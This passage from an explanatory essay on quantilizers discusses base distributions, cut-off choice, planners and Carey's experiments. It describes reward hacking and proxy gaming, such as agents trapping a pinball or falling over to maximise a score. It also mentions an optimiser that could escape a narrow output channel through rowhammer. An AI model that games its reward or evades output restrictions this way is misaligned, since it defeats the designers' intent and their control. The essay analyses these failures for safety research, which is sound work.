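| Imitator, 99% right per cell | 0.6 | 0.7 bits | 1.7 times |

Unlike a wrong Sudoku solution, a 50-step plan in the real world could do harm. At the cut-off in the first row, Taylor's bound is informative only if catastrophic plans are rarer than one in 5 × 10^47. They may well be that rare, since most random sequences of actions achieve nothing. But useful plans are also very rare, and the risk depends on the ratio of high-scoring catastrophic plans to useful ones. If the two are equally common, the quantilizer picks a catastrophe half the time. A uniform distribution contains no information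 about human caution that would make useful plans relatively more common. Turner and Baker had a similar worry about satisficing, that a random plan that passes a high threshold for diamonds might still tend to involve building a dangerous superintelligence.

Choosing uniformly among programs instead of actions favours short programs. If all programs are written as bit strings of the same length, one that needs only 200 bits is 2^800 times as likely to be chosen as one that needs 1,000, because its unused bits can take any value. A short program that searches for a high score by any means could therefore be far more likely than a long one that does the job carefully. Uniform distributions are reasonable only where good options are common, as in the small worlds of the reward-corruption agent described earlier.

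Records of what people have done are a better source for the base distribution, and Carey's experiments used them. People survived these plans, and someone can look up what happened afterwards. But a recorded plan fits the situation it was made in, just as the solution to one Sudoku puzzle doesn't solve another. A thousand recordings also can't support a cut-off below 0.001, where only one plan is left. To get plans for new situations, designers have to train a model that generalises from the records, and the base distribution is then learned.

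*Quantilizers and Generative Models* sets a demanding standard for such a model, which must never produce a bad output even when sampled many times. Jermyn thinks designers might meet this standard if they ask the model to imitate only the kinds of people who are common in the training data. But even a faithful imitation has the faults of the people it imitates. Jermyn gives the example of a model that plays a biologist whose very beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

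The base distribution also determines which strategies a quantilizer avoids. In an example from a MIRI announcement, an AI told to cure cancer could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if its base distribution gives that strategy a very low probability. In the same announcement, MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Imitating typical behaviour is already risky in those settings, and selecting from it can increase the risk.

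Human behaviour is a poor base for a different reason when the task is beyond people. In the discussion that Altair's question started, one commenter pointed out that curing cancer requires an AI to do something unlikely, so its designers can't also restrict it to likely actions. With a human base distribution, a cure may be as rare as a correct Sudoku among grids filled with random digits.

The three views differ little on the base distribution. Gillen and the supporters of training both expect a learned one for broad tasks, and SatisfIA's planner doesn't need one. It is harder to say whether people can test a learned distribution well enough to choose q.

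### Setting the cut-off from harm or from accuracy

The simplest method sets q = k/r, where r is the harm that designers will tolerate and k is the average hidden harm of ordinary plans. Designers can choose r, but they have to measure k. The proxy can't measure this harm, so someone has to examine outcomes by other means, and rare disasters take many samples to measure. Suppose 1,000 sampled plans are all harmless. At the usual 95% confidence level, the rate of catastrophe could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and with q = 0.01 the bound then allows a 30% chance of catastrophe. To lower that bound to 1 in 1,000, the designers would need to sample about 300,000 plans and find no catastrophes.

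A second method, from Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), treats the proxy as an estimate of true utility that is accurate on average across the base distribution. The designers know the average error, ε, but not which plans it affects, so they assume the worst case. The agent can also do nothing, for a utility of zero. Taylor shows that the best response is to quantilize if some quantilizer guarantees a utility above zero, and otherwise to do nothing.

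If proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base distribution, the guarantee is

1 − q/2 − ε/q,

which is highest at q = √(2ε). An average error of 0.01 gives a cut-off of 0.14, and if the average error exceeds 0.5, the agent should do nothing. Halving q requires a proxy four times as accurate. To justify q = 0.01, the average error must be at most 0.00005. Without further assumptions about the errors, showing this with 95% confidence takes at least 60,000 rated plans, none of which the proxy overrated. Gillen's rule allows for more detailed knowledge of where the proxy is uncertain, but it also relies on correct ratings of a sample of ordinary plans.

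Work on language models uses the same kind of assumption. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a sampling method that is optimal if the reward model's average squared error is small on outputs from the base model. Ordinary best-of-N can do badly even when this assumption holds. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which its loss compared with an ideal policy is at least about 0.17 × ε × √N, where N is the number of draws and ε is the reward model's typical error. The proof uses a bad answer with a base probability of about 3/N, which has a 95% chance of appearing among N draws. Increasing the number of draws from ten to a thousand can therefore allow an error that was too rare to matter to determine which answer is chosen.

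### Setting the cut-off by trial

Designers could also increase the strength of selection until the results stop improving. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), calls a version of this "chill optimization". People optimise the best proxy they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, so they don't have to measure it. Neth admits that this is hard to know in general, because the damage may be delayed or true utility may be falling for reasons unrelated to the optimisation.

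HedgeTune, an algorithm from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, searches automatically for the best setting. It needs both the true scores and the proxy scores of a sample of outputs. The paper supports the method with a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, which would make the best setting easy to find. The theorem is too strong as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. For example, suppose that plans between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the proxy and plans in the top 0.1% have a true reward of 1, and all others have a true reward of 0. Under best-of-n, the average true reward rises from 0.10 to 0.17 at n = 4, falls to about 0.03 at n = 25 and rises to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The *AISC team report* has a similar example, "Goodhart's rollercoaster", in which the proxy has errors of several typical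 sizes and true utility rises and falls repeatedly as the proxy score increases.

Predicting the turning point from theory is no easier. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems with right and wrong answers whose scores follow bell curves. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, so with enough draws the best wrong answer overtakes the best right one. This happens at roughly

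n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2 instead, it is about 270,000. A small error in estimating the spread could therefore put the setting off by a factor of a thousand.

Trials also miss rare failures. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, the chance that best-of-n finds an exploit depends on how rare the exploit is and how many samples are drawn. If one output in a million is an exploit with the highest possible score, a test of 1,000 answers with n = 100 has about a 10% chance of finding it. A million answers in use, with the same n, would contain about a hundred exploits. Trials are therefore a sensible way to set q when failures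 are frequent, visible and minor, but a poor way when the failure that matters is rare and irreversible, which is the case quantilizers were designed for.

In principle, a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns about its environment, but *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* leaves open when it could do so. The agent would still need evidence about true utility that the corrupted reward doesn't supply.

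### Leaving out the highest-scoring plans

Altair's idea is to remove the highest-scoring plans, so an agent with q = 0.1 could discard the top 1% and choose from the next 9%. AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* says that this would probably help, but that proving it would take many extra assumptions about the utility function or the base distribution.

The change has only a small downside. The agent now chooses from 9% of the distribution instead of 10%, so a plan can become up to 11.1 times as likely as under the base distribution, instead of 10 times. This makes the guarantee about 11% worse, and the average rank falls from 0.95 to 0.945. But expected harm falls whenever the top 1% contains more than a tenth of the harm in the top 10%, and it falls to zero if the top 1% contains all of that harm.

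So the designers have to assume that harm is concentrated at the top. This is plausible for a robot that stacks blocks, where the main danger may be a few freak plans with near-perfect scores, but less plausible when a harmful strategy comes in many versions, some of which score only moderately well. Taylor's bound needs no such assumption, which is why the standard quantilizer keeps the top. Removing a thin slice is still a reasonable bet if the designers have some evidence that harm is concentrated there. But removing a larger slice weakens the guarantee more, and choosing only among plans between the 98th and 99th percentiles would weaken it tenfold.

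### Why not let the agent correct for its own errors?

The AI Safety Camp team argues that a well-calibrated agent needs no cut-off because it can correct for errors in the proxy. Searching for a high score favours plans whose proxy scores are too high, so the agent replaces each score with the true utility it expects given that score. If its beliefs are right, the plan with the highest corrected score will, on average, be worth as much as the agent expects.

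For example, suppose true utility follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's error also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for 90% of plans and 10 for the rest. A plan that scores 2.7 is then worth about 1.8 on average. A plan that scores 5 is worth only about 0.07, because such a high score almost always comes from a large error. An agent that knows these figures will choose the first plan.

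Now suppose the agent believes that only one plan in a million has the large error. It will value the second plan at about 4 and choose it. The agent reasons correctly, but one wrong number in its prior brings back the original problem. The team describes this as Goodhart's law one level up, and adding beliefs about those beliefs only moves the problem up another level.

Experience might correct the number, but Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that Bayesian reasoning doesn't guarantee this. The usual guarantees require one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, and the world is far more complicated than any hypothesis an agent inside it can hold. Learning methods that ensure calibrated estimates (not systematically too high or too low) do better against the regressional form of Goodhart's law. But they need many examples, and an agent has rarely tried extreme plans.

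Demski also doubts that spreading belief across many utility functions protects the right one. Suppose an agent maximises the average of ten utility functions, one of which is right. One plan scores 0.7 on all ten. Another scores 0.8 on the nine wrong ones and 0 on the right one. The agent prefers the second plan because its average is 0.72.

Stuart Armstrong's claim that uncertainty could defeat Goodhart's law had prompted Demski's post. Armstrong replied that human values probably fall steeply when something essential is missing. If the second plan scored −10 on the true function instead of 0, its average would be −0.28 and the agent would reject it. Armstrong's reply works if the designers know that values have this shape and build it into every candidate function. Armstrong and Demski agreed that such information reduces the problem, but neither was sure that it could remove it.

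A cut-off requires much less knowledge than the calibrated agent needs. To choose between plans that score 2.7 and 5, that agent must know how the proxy's errors are distributed among extreme plans. A quantilizer's designers need only the proxy's average error on ordinary plans, which they can at least try to measure. The drawback is that a cut-off limits the agent even when its beliefs are good. Demski finds quantilizing appealing partly because greater certainty about the goal permits more optimisation, whereas merely representing uncertainty shouldn't permit an unlimited amount. Demski presents this as an intuition that may be wrong, and the AI Safety Camp team's unfinished tests don't show whether it is right.

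### Making good plans common

Even a well-chosen cut-off doesn't help if good plans are too rare. In a separate analysis of quantilizers, Armstrong pictures all plans on a chart of proxy score against hidden cost. Quantilizing works when many plans score well at low cost and only the extreme scorers are dangerous. It fails if q is so large that most selected plans are mediocre, or so small that nearly all have a high cost. If every high-scoring plan has a high cost, no cut-off works and the designers need a different proxy.

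Armstrong also considers an agent that chooses among plans that score within a few per cent of the maximum, however rare they are. This avoids mediocre plans, but it makes it more likely that all the plans the agent chooses among are harmful.

Armstrong's most practical suggestion is to change the environment instead of the agent. Suppose the task is to make one paperclip, and the utility function gives no credit for a second. The designers leave basic machinery for melting and stretching steel within reach of the AI's manipulator arms. They can then be fairly confident that a safe plan with a high score exists, because they could carry one out themselves. He expects there to be many similar safe plans. Because utility is capped, the designers also know the maximum score, which suits the version of the agent that stays within a few per cent of that maximum.

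The effect can be large. Suppose one base plan in a million succeeds safely, another one in a million gets the same score harmfully, and q is just large enough to include both. The quantilizer then causes harm half the time. If the new machinery raises the share of safe, successful plans to one in ten and leaves the harmful share unchanged, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes harm about once in 100,000 runs.

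This still requires a sensible base distribution, since random arm movements will almost never make a paperclip, even with the right tools nearby. It also requires people to foresee at least one safe way of doing the job. They can do this for making a paperclip, but nobody knows which tools to provide for finding a cancer cure.

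## How the cost of finding plans grows with optimisation power

A base distribution and a cut-off determine which plans a quantilizer may choose, but a planner has to find one of them. The main argument for Gillen's prediction that powerful soft optimisers might need learned planners is that the simplest hand-written planner needs twice as much computation for each additional bit of optimisation power.

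### Plain sampling

That planner draws plans until one falls in the top fraction q, which takes 1/q draws on average. The table shows how long the search would last if drawing and scoring one plan took a second.

| Optimisation power | Average number of draws | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about a thousand | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | about a million | 12 days |
| 30 bits | about a billion | 34 years |
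| 40 bits | about a trillion | 35,000 years |

A million computers working in parallel would cut the 40-bit search to 13 days, but a 50-bit search would still take them 36 years.

A better base distribution shortens the search far more than faster computers do. In the Sudoku example, replacing random digits with a fairly good imitator cut the number of attempts from about 5 × 10^47 to 194. Training a better model of human behaviour therefore also speeds up hand-written search, so the doubling alone doesn't show that the planner has to be learned.

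Nor does training a planner automatically avoid the cost. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider algorithms that learn a KL-penalised policy π* by drawing answers from a language model γ. For a simplified class of models, they prove that in the worst case any such algorithm needs a number of draws of at least the order of

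C = max π*(a)/γ(a).

This is the same largest factor as in Taylor's theorem, and for a quantilizer it equals 1/q. The proof also covers algorithms that draw from partly trained versions of the model. An algorithm can score far fewer answers than this, but it still has to draw the rest.

An algorithm needs fewer draws if it can learn something from partial answers. Suppose an answer has ten steps and π* makes the right choice at each step ten times as likely. The whole answer then becomes ten billion times as likely. Foster and colleagues show that if the value of a partial answer has a simple enough form, the number of draws needed by an algorithm that explores step by step depends on the factor of ten, not the ten billion. A hand-written loop such as Gillen's stepwise planner can also use information about partial answers if a learned model supplies it.

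### Selecting at every step

A hand-written planner can use fewer draws by quantilizing each step separately, so that its optimisation power adds up from step to step. With T steps and a cut-off of q, it needs about T/q draws to make some plans up to (1/q)^T times as likely. For ten steps at q = 0.1, that is about a hundred draws instead of ten billion.

Quantilizing each decision separately gives a weaker guarantee than quantilizing whole plans, especially where a combination of choices can do harm. Suppose an agent decides each night which of a building's ten alarm sensors to switch off to save power. People switch off each sensor 1% of the time, independently, so all ten are off with probability 10^−20. If the proxy rewards saving power, an agent that quantilizes the decision about each sensor at q = 0.01 switches off all ten every night. A quantilizer that chose among plans for all ten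 sensors with the same q would do so with probability at most 10^−18.

If only the combination is harmful, because any one working sensor can raise the alarm, selecting at every step has turned a negligible risk into a certainty. But if each missing sensor does its own small harm whatever the others do, expected harm rises only a hundredfold. When the hidden cost is a sum of costs c_t from separate steps,

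E[Σ c_t] ≤ Σ E_γ[c_t]/q = E_γ[Σ c_t]/q,

which is no worse than the bound for a single decision. This requires the steps to be independent as well as the costs to be additive. An early choice must not lead to situations in which even ordinary human choices are dangerous. Taylor analysed this case as a series of unrelated games, but few long projects are like that.

### Kosoy's quantilal policy

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy extended the idea to steps that affect one another. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes a known Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Each state s has a visible reward R(s) and a hidden, non-negative penalty P(s). The designers also have a trusted policy γ, which could describe what people do in each state.

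Let d_π(s) be the share of its time that a policy π spends in state s, counting earlier time more heavily if the designers discount the future. The designers know only that the average penalty under γ is at most 1, and a constant η sets how much the penalty matters. The quantilal policy has the best worst case over all penalties that satisfy this condition. By the argument behind Taylor's theorem, the worst penalty falls entirely on the state that π visits most disproportionately, so the policy maximises

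E_π[R] − η × max over s of d_π(s)/d_γ(s).

The last factor corresponds to 1/q. If the agent could divide its time freely among states, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer over states, but the agent may have to pass through low-value states to reach good ones.

For example, suppose people spend 90% of their time in a corridor worth 0 points, 9% in a workshop worth 10, and 1% in a storeroom worth 11, and η is 0.5. An agent that could divide its time freely would spend 90% of it in the workshop and 10% in the storeroom, ten times the human share of each. Its guarantee would be 10.1 − 0.5 × 10 = 5.1 points, compared with about 0.5 for imitation. If the agent must spend at least 40% of its time walking between rooms but can divide the rest freely, its best policy spends 54% in the workshop and 6% in the storeroom, which lowers the largest factor to 6 and the guarantee to 3.06.

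To find the best guarantee in general, Kosoy uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the penalty P and a value V(s) for each state. With a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, the program makes the expected value of the starting state as small as possible, subject to

V(s) ≥ (1 − λ)(R(s) − ηP(s)) + λ × E[V(s′) | s, a]

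for every state s and action a, where s′ is the next state. The penalty must also be non-negative and have an average of at most 1 under γ. The first constraint ensures that V is at least what the best policy could earn against that penalty, so the minimum is the best guarantee available. Computers can solve such programs, and find the policy itself, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Kosoy concludes that quantilization is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

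With geometric discounting, the policy can also depend on the current state alone, but it usually has to choose actions at random, which an ordinary optimal policy doesn't need to do.

This is the strongest result in favour of hand-written planning, because it handles dependent steps exactly and without trial and error. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number usually grows exponentially with the number of things a state has to record. For the method to account for the danger of switching off all ten alarm sensors, the state must record which ones are off. That gives 1,024 combinations with two unknowns each, so the program is easy to solve. With 40 sensors, it would have more than two trillion unknowns. An agent that writes software or runs a laboratory has to keep track of far more than 40 facts, and nobody can give it an exact table of what each action leads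 to. SatisfIA's recursive planner has the same problem. Kosoy left unknown environments, partial observation and continuous states for later work.

### Repeated selection

Hand-written planners can also search without listing every state. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of plans, keeps the best few per cent, fits a new distribution to them and draws the next batch from it. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) describes the method as a powerful search tool for control problems.

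Selection compounds over repeated rounds. Suppose each new batch were drawn exactly from the base distribution restricted to plans at least as good as the survivors. After r rounds that each keep the top tenth, the plans would come from the top 1/10^r of the base distribution. Twelve rounds of 100 plans each would provide about 40 bits of optimisation with 1,200 draws instead of a trillion.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) study a closely related method for estimating the probability of rare events in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*. Each round discards the k worst of n candidates and draws k better ones to replace them. With n = 100 and k = 10, reaching 40 bits would take about 260 rounds and 2,700 draws. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset prove that the estimated probability is unbiased for any k if the replacements come from exactly the right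 conditional distribution. A soft optimiser could use that estimate to stop at a chosen q, so in principle it could search with few draws and still keep its optimisation within a known limit.

The hard part is drawing the replacements, which a program usually makes by changing a surviving plan slightly and keeping the result if it still scores well enough. This works when good plans resemble slightly worse ones, but it fails when the program is searching for a 40-bit password. Every wrong guess gets the same score, so the survivors of each round are no closer to the answer.

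The cross-entropy method avoids the difficulty by fitting a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve, but this can lose the quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose that plans are points on a line, higher points score better, and the base distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. After ten rounds of keeping the top tenth and fitting a new bell curve, the distribution has shrunk almost to a single point, about 3 standard deviations above the original mean. Plans near that point are about 600,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. A quantilizer reaches the same average score without making any plan more than about 270 times as likely, so the program would have used a great deal of extra optimisation power for very little benefit. This would not be obvious from its code, which would still look like a loop that keeps the top tenth.

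Luck causes another problem, similar to the one Kolb raised about ranking whole courses of events. Goschin and colleagues show that when scores are noisy, keeping the top percentage of plans optimises a quantile of the score instead of its expected value. Suppose half of 1,000 plans always score 5, and the other half are gambles that score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. Most or all of the top 100 scores will come from gambles, although a gamble scores only 2 on average. Goschin and colleagues propose a variant that effectively optimises expected value, so designers can correct this fault without training a planner.

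### Storing a search in a network

A hand-written search starts again for every decision, while a trained planner can reuse what it has learned. If the search takes a million draws per decision and training a network takes a hundred million, the network takes less total computation after about a hundred decisions.

*Actor-Expert* (Lim, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with the cross-entropy method itself. Some robots choose from a continuous range of actions, and an earlier system ran the cross-entropy method at every step to find the best one. Lim and colleagues instead train a policy network to put increasing probability on high-value actions in each state. In their experiments, the network did at least as well as running the search every time and needed less computation. What the network learns in one state can also help it in another.

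Their network is meant to eventually concentrate on the best actions, which is maximisation. A learned soft optimiser needs a target short of that, such as the top 1% of the base distribution or the best-of-n distribution that distillation methods use. Otherwise the network learns the results of a stronger search than its designers wanted.

Chess provided an early large-scale example of storing the results of search in a network. The game has too many positions to memorise and too many continuations for naive search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the judgements of a search-based chess engine. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the result as grandmaster-level play without search. The latter paper's own network, CF-240M,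 found the only drawing move in a difficult position and a famous long king walk played by Nigel Short.

These networks show that one trained function can store much of what a search would find. But the search had to be run first, because Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on evaluations from a hand-written search algorithm. The strongest chess engines at the time still used explicit search, guided by learned evaluations. The evidence from chess is therefore stronger for learning the evaluation than for removing the hand-written search loop.

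### Whether reinforcement learning finds new plans

For most tasks no strong engine exists to copy, so a model has to find successful plans during its own training. The trained model offers optimisation power that plain sampling cannot if it can learn to produce plans that sampling would practically never find. If training can only reinforce plans the model already produces occasionally, it mainly saves time.

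Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on language models trained with rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems before this training than after it, given 128 attempts. The researchers also read the original model's answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

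On this evidence, training builds into the model selection that a sampling loop could have done. A problem that the original model solves once in 256 attempts takes 8 bits of selection, and training lets the model solve it on the first attempt. However, training captures only part of what sampling can achieve. Under each of six training algorithms, the trained model's first-attempt success rate remained more than 40 percentage points below the original model's success rate with 256 attempts. Training the model to copy a stronger one worked better and raised success at every number of attempts.

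Later work showed that what training can find depends on what it rewards. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a small model had to write programs in an invented language for sorting robots. It solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts. Training with a pass-or-fail reward stalled because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers then rewarded the model for each test a program passed, and later switched back to pass or fail. Complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Partial credit played the same role as the intermediate thresholds in repeated selection.

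The fall in pass@k may also be weaker evidence about new abilities than it seems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved once in eight attempts is almost certain to be solved in 256, so more training on it cannot raise pass@256 but still narrows the range of answers. In their main experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised first-attempt success from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR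 Training*, likewise find that training on hard problems extends a model's abilities most, although long training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones.

Improving individual steps can also extend what a model can do. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a five-step task, which succeeds 0.24% of the time if each step succeeds 30% of the time. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the whole task succeeds 17% of the time, about 69 times as often. They trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, and success on tasks with two to five operations closely followed the product of the step probabilities. The same compounding makes stepwise quantilization both powerful and risky, and a planner can gain this ability from short exercises without ever seeing a complete plan.

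But knowing the separate steps is not always enough to solve a problem that combines them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while one that had seen only the separate skills made no progress. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports better transfer on a number puzzle, where training generalised to larger puzzles and to solutions with unfamiliar structures. *OMEGA* (2025) found almost no success on mathematics problems that needed a new strategy.

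*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) explains much of this disagreement by what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them common. If it has the separate skills but never combines them, training may fail until a few worked examples make complete solutions possible. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. Qu's experiments used three small models and artificial tasks, but the explanation agrees with the worst-case theorem about draws. Reinforcement learning needs fewer draws than plain sampling when it has partial credit, reusable steps or examples to work from, and stalls when it has none of these.

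### Hand-written sampling against a trained model

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tries to get the benefits of this training from a hand-written sampler. The sampler draws answers with probability proportional to γ(a)^α, where α is greater than 1, which favours answers that already have a high probability as a whole under the model. It repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses a fixed rule to decide whether to keep the change. It uses no training or reward, yet its single answers were about as good as those of a model trained by reinforcement learning.

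The method is slow. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to rewriting at random places when only a few uncertain choices matter, and concentrates the rewriting on those choices. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with an approximation that takes less compute and matched or beat it on several benchmarks.

Hand-written sampling works less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on 120 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Reinforcement learning raised its first-attempt success from 10.0% to 19.3%, while the sampler brought no consistent gain. But when the original model wrote the answers and used the trained model's choice at the 4% of positions where their preferred next words differed, it recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making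 every answer begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of using the trained model's choices later in the answer.

This is good evidence that a trained planner can learn a few important decisions that simple hand-written rules miss, but weaker evidence against a hand-built quantilizer, because the sampler had no score to select by. In the same experiments, the original model solved 30% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Running the original model in a loop with a perfect checker would therefore have beaten the trained model's first attempt, using about eight times as much text. The trained model solved 40% when it also had 16 attempts, so where someone can check the results, the best planner in this comparison is a trained model inside a hand-written loop.

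### The comparison with a bit-limited optimiser

One critic of quantilizers has argued that all this effort achieves nothing new, because a quantilizer with cut-off q performs about as well as a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to log2(1/q) bits. MIRI researchers had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and found this unsatisfactory, so the critic regards quantilizers as a failure too.

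Suppose the base distribution gives every strategy with an n-bit description a probability of at least about 2^−n. A quantilizer with q slightly below this probability must then choose something at least as good as the best such strategy. Conversely, a short program can generate a long numbered list of pseudo-random samples from the base distribution. About one in 2^n of them belongs to the top 2^−n, so writing down the number of the first one takes about n bits. The optimiser can output that number with an instruction to carry out the corresponding plan. Both directions hold up to a fixed number of extra bits.

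The assumption about short descriptions matters a great deal. It fits a uniform distribution over programs, which is a dangerous base distribution anyway. One reply gives the example of people who make coffee by remote-controlling a robot and succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 that uses their behaviour as its base distribution is comparable to an imitator of those people whose two-bit random seed is chosen by an optimiser. The optimiser can choose among four ordinary human attempts, which raises the chance of coffee to 15 in 16 but makes no attempt more than four times as likely. For a trusted base distribution and a few bits, the comparison therefore restates the reason quantilizers are safe. With 40 bits, the optimiser could choose among about a trillion attempts, some of them very strange, and Taylor's bound would be much weaker.

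According to the same reply, two systems can perform equally well and still work differently inside. A perfect optimiser with a narrow output might find another way to affect the world, for example through rowhammer, which changes data in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A loop that draws plans, scores them and picks one does not search for such a route, although a sampled plan could contain one.

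The comparison also leaves out how much computation the search takes. The perfect optimiser gets the right number without searching, while a sampling loop has to try about 2^n plans to find it. To pick the right plan from a trillion without trying them, a learned planner would have to predict the consequences of plans extremely well. At that level of power, the critic's description of a capable optimiser behind a narrow output fits the learned planner much better than it fits the loop.

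## Whether the safety guarantee survives when parts are learned

Taylor's bound holds for any base distribution, learned or not, if the plans follow the quantilizer's formula and k is the average hidden harm of the distribution that the program samples from. A hand-written loop around a trained imitator meets the first condition. It also meets the second, and the bound applies in full, if the designers got k by examining plans that the imitator produced. The bound may not apply at all if they got k by reasoning that people are fairly safe and that the imitator resembles people.

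### How an imitator's errors enter the bound

Let τ be the distribution of plans that people actually choose, and γ the imitator's version of it. Suppose γ copies τ perfectly, except that with probability ε it produces a plan nobody would ever choose. If no plan does more than H units of harm, then

E_Q[c] ≤ (E_τ[c] + εH)/q.

Ordinary training does little to keep ε small, because it penalises an imitator for giving low probability to what people did, and only indirectly for giving some probability to what they would never do. In this example, the penalty for the spurious plans is −log(1 − ε), or about ε. With ε = 0.0001, that is about 0.0001 nats per plan, which is too small to notice on a training curve. But if the spurious plans all get top scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one of them 1% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 always picks one.

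More generally, if π is the distribution that the finished system acts from, then for every plan

π(a)/τ(a) = π(a)/γ(a) × γ(a)/τ(a).

A true quantilizer keeps the first factor at or below 1/q. The second factor measures the imitator's error, and it is largest on rare plans. If people choose a plan 20% of the time and the imitator chooses it 22%, the factor is 1.1. If people choose a plan once in a billion times and the imitator once in 100,000, the factor is 10,000 before any selection. A trained planner can also push the first factor above 1/q, since training does not guarantee that its outputs follow Q exactly.

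Errors in a learned proxy or world model are less of a problem for the theorem. If the world model makes a plan look better than it is, the difference counts towards k like any other hidden cost. This may make k large, but the formula still holds. A badly chosen score would also mislead a quantilizer written entirely by hand, so such failures aren't an argument against learning the base distribution or the planner.

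### Carey's theorems and experiments

Carey tested quantilizers with learned parts, but the theorems in the same paper cover only the decision rule and assume that everything else is exact. They support quantilizing only if the unstated part of the reward has an upper bound.

If the hidden effects of plans have neither a ceiling nor a floor, the average effect of human choices doesn't limit the harm from any rule other than imitation, because such a rule must choose some plan more often than people do and another less often. Suppose people choose A and B equally often, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always chooses A. If A has a hidden cost of 1,000 and B a hidden benefit of 1,000, the human average is zero and the quantilizer's is −1,000. Replacing 1,000 with a million leaves the human average at zero but lowers the quantilizer's to −1,000,000.

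Now suppose that hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit has none. The best plan scores 100, the average human plan scores 50 with an average hidden loss of 1, and no plan can lose more than 30. Maximising then guarantees 70 and imitation guarantees 49. A quantilizer whose plans score 95 on average guarantees only 65, because every plan it selects could lose the full 30 while the plans it rejects have enough hidden benefit to keep the average loss across human plans at 1. If the limit on losses is 60 instead, imitation has the best guarantee, still 49, while the quantilizer guarantees 35.

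Carey then built three tasks in which the score differs from what the designer wants.

| Task | Score | What the designer wants | Human demonstrations | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
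| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

In each task, Carey trained a quantilizer network on the best-scoring demonstrations by behavioural cloning, in which the network learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current situation. The comparison included a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the score. Carey trained each imitator and quantilizer with five random seeds.

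The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01. Larger values of q did little better than imitation in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper is inconsistent about which values of q it tested. Its description of the methods gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, which excludes the successful value of 0.01, while its results chart shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

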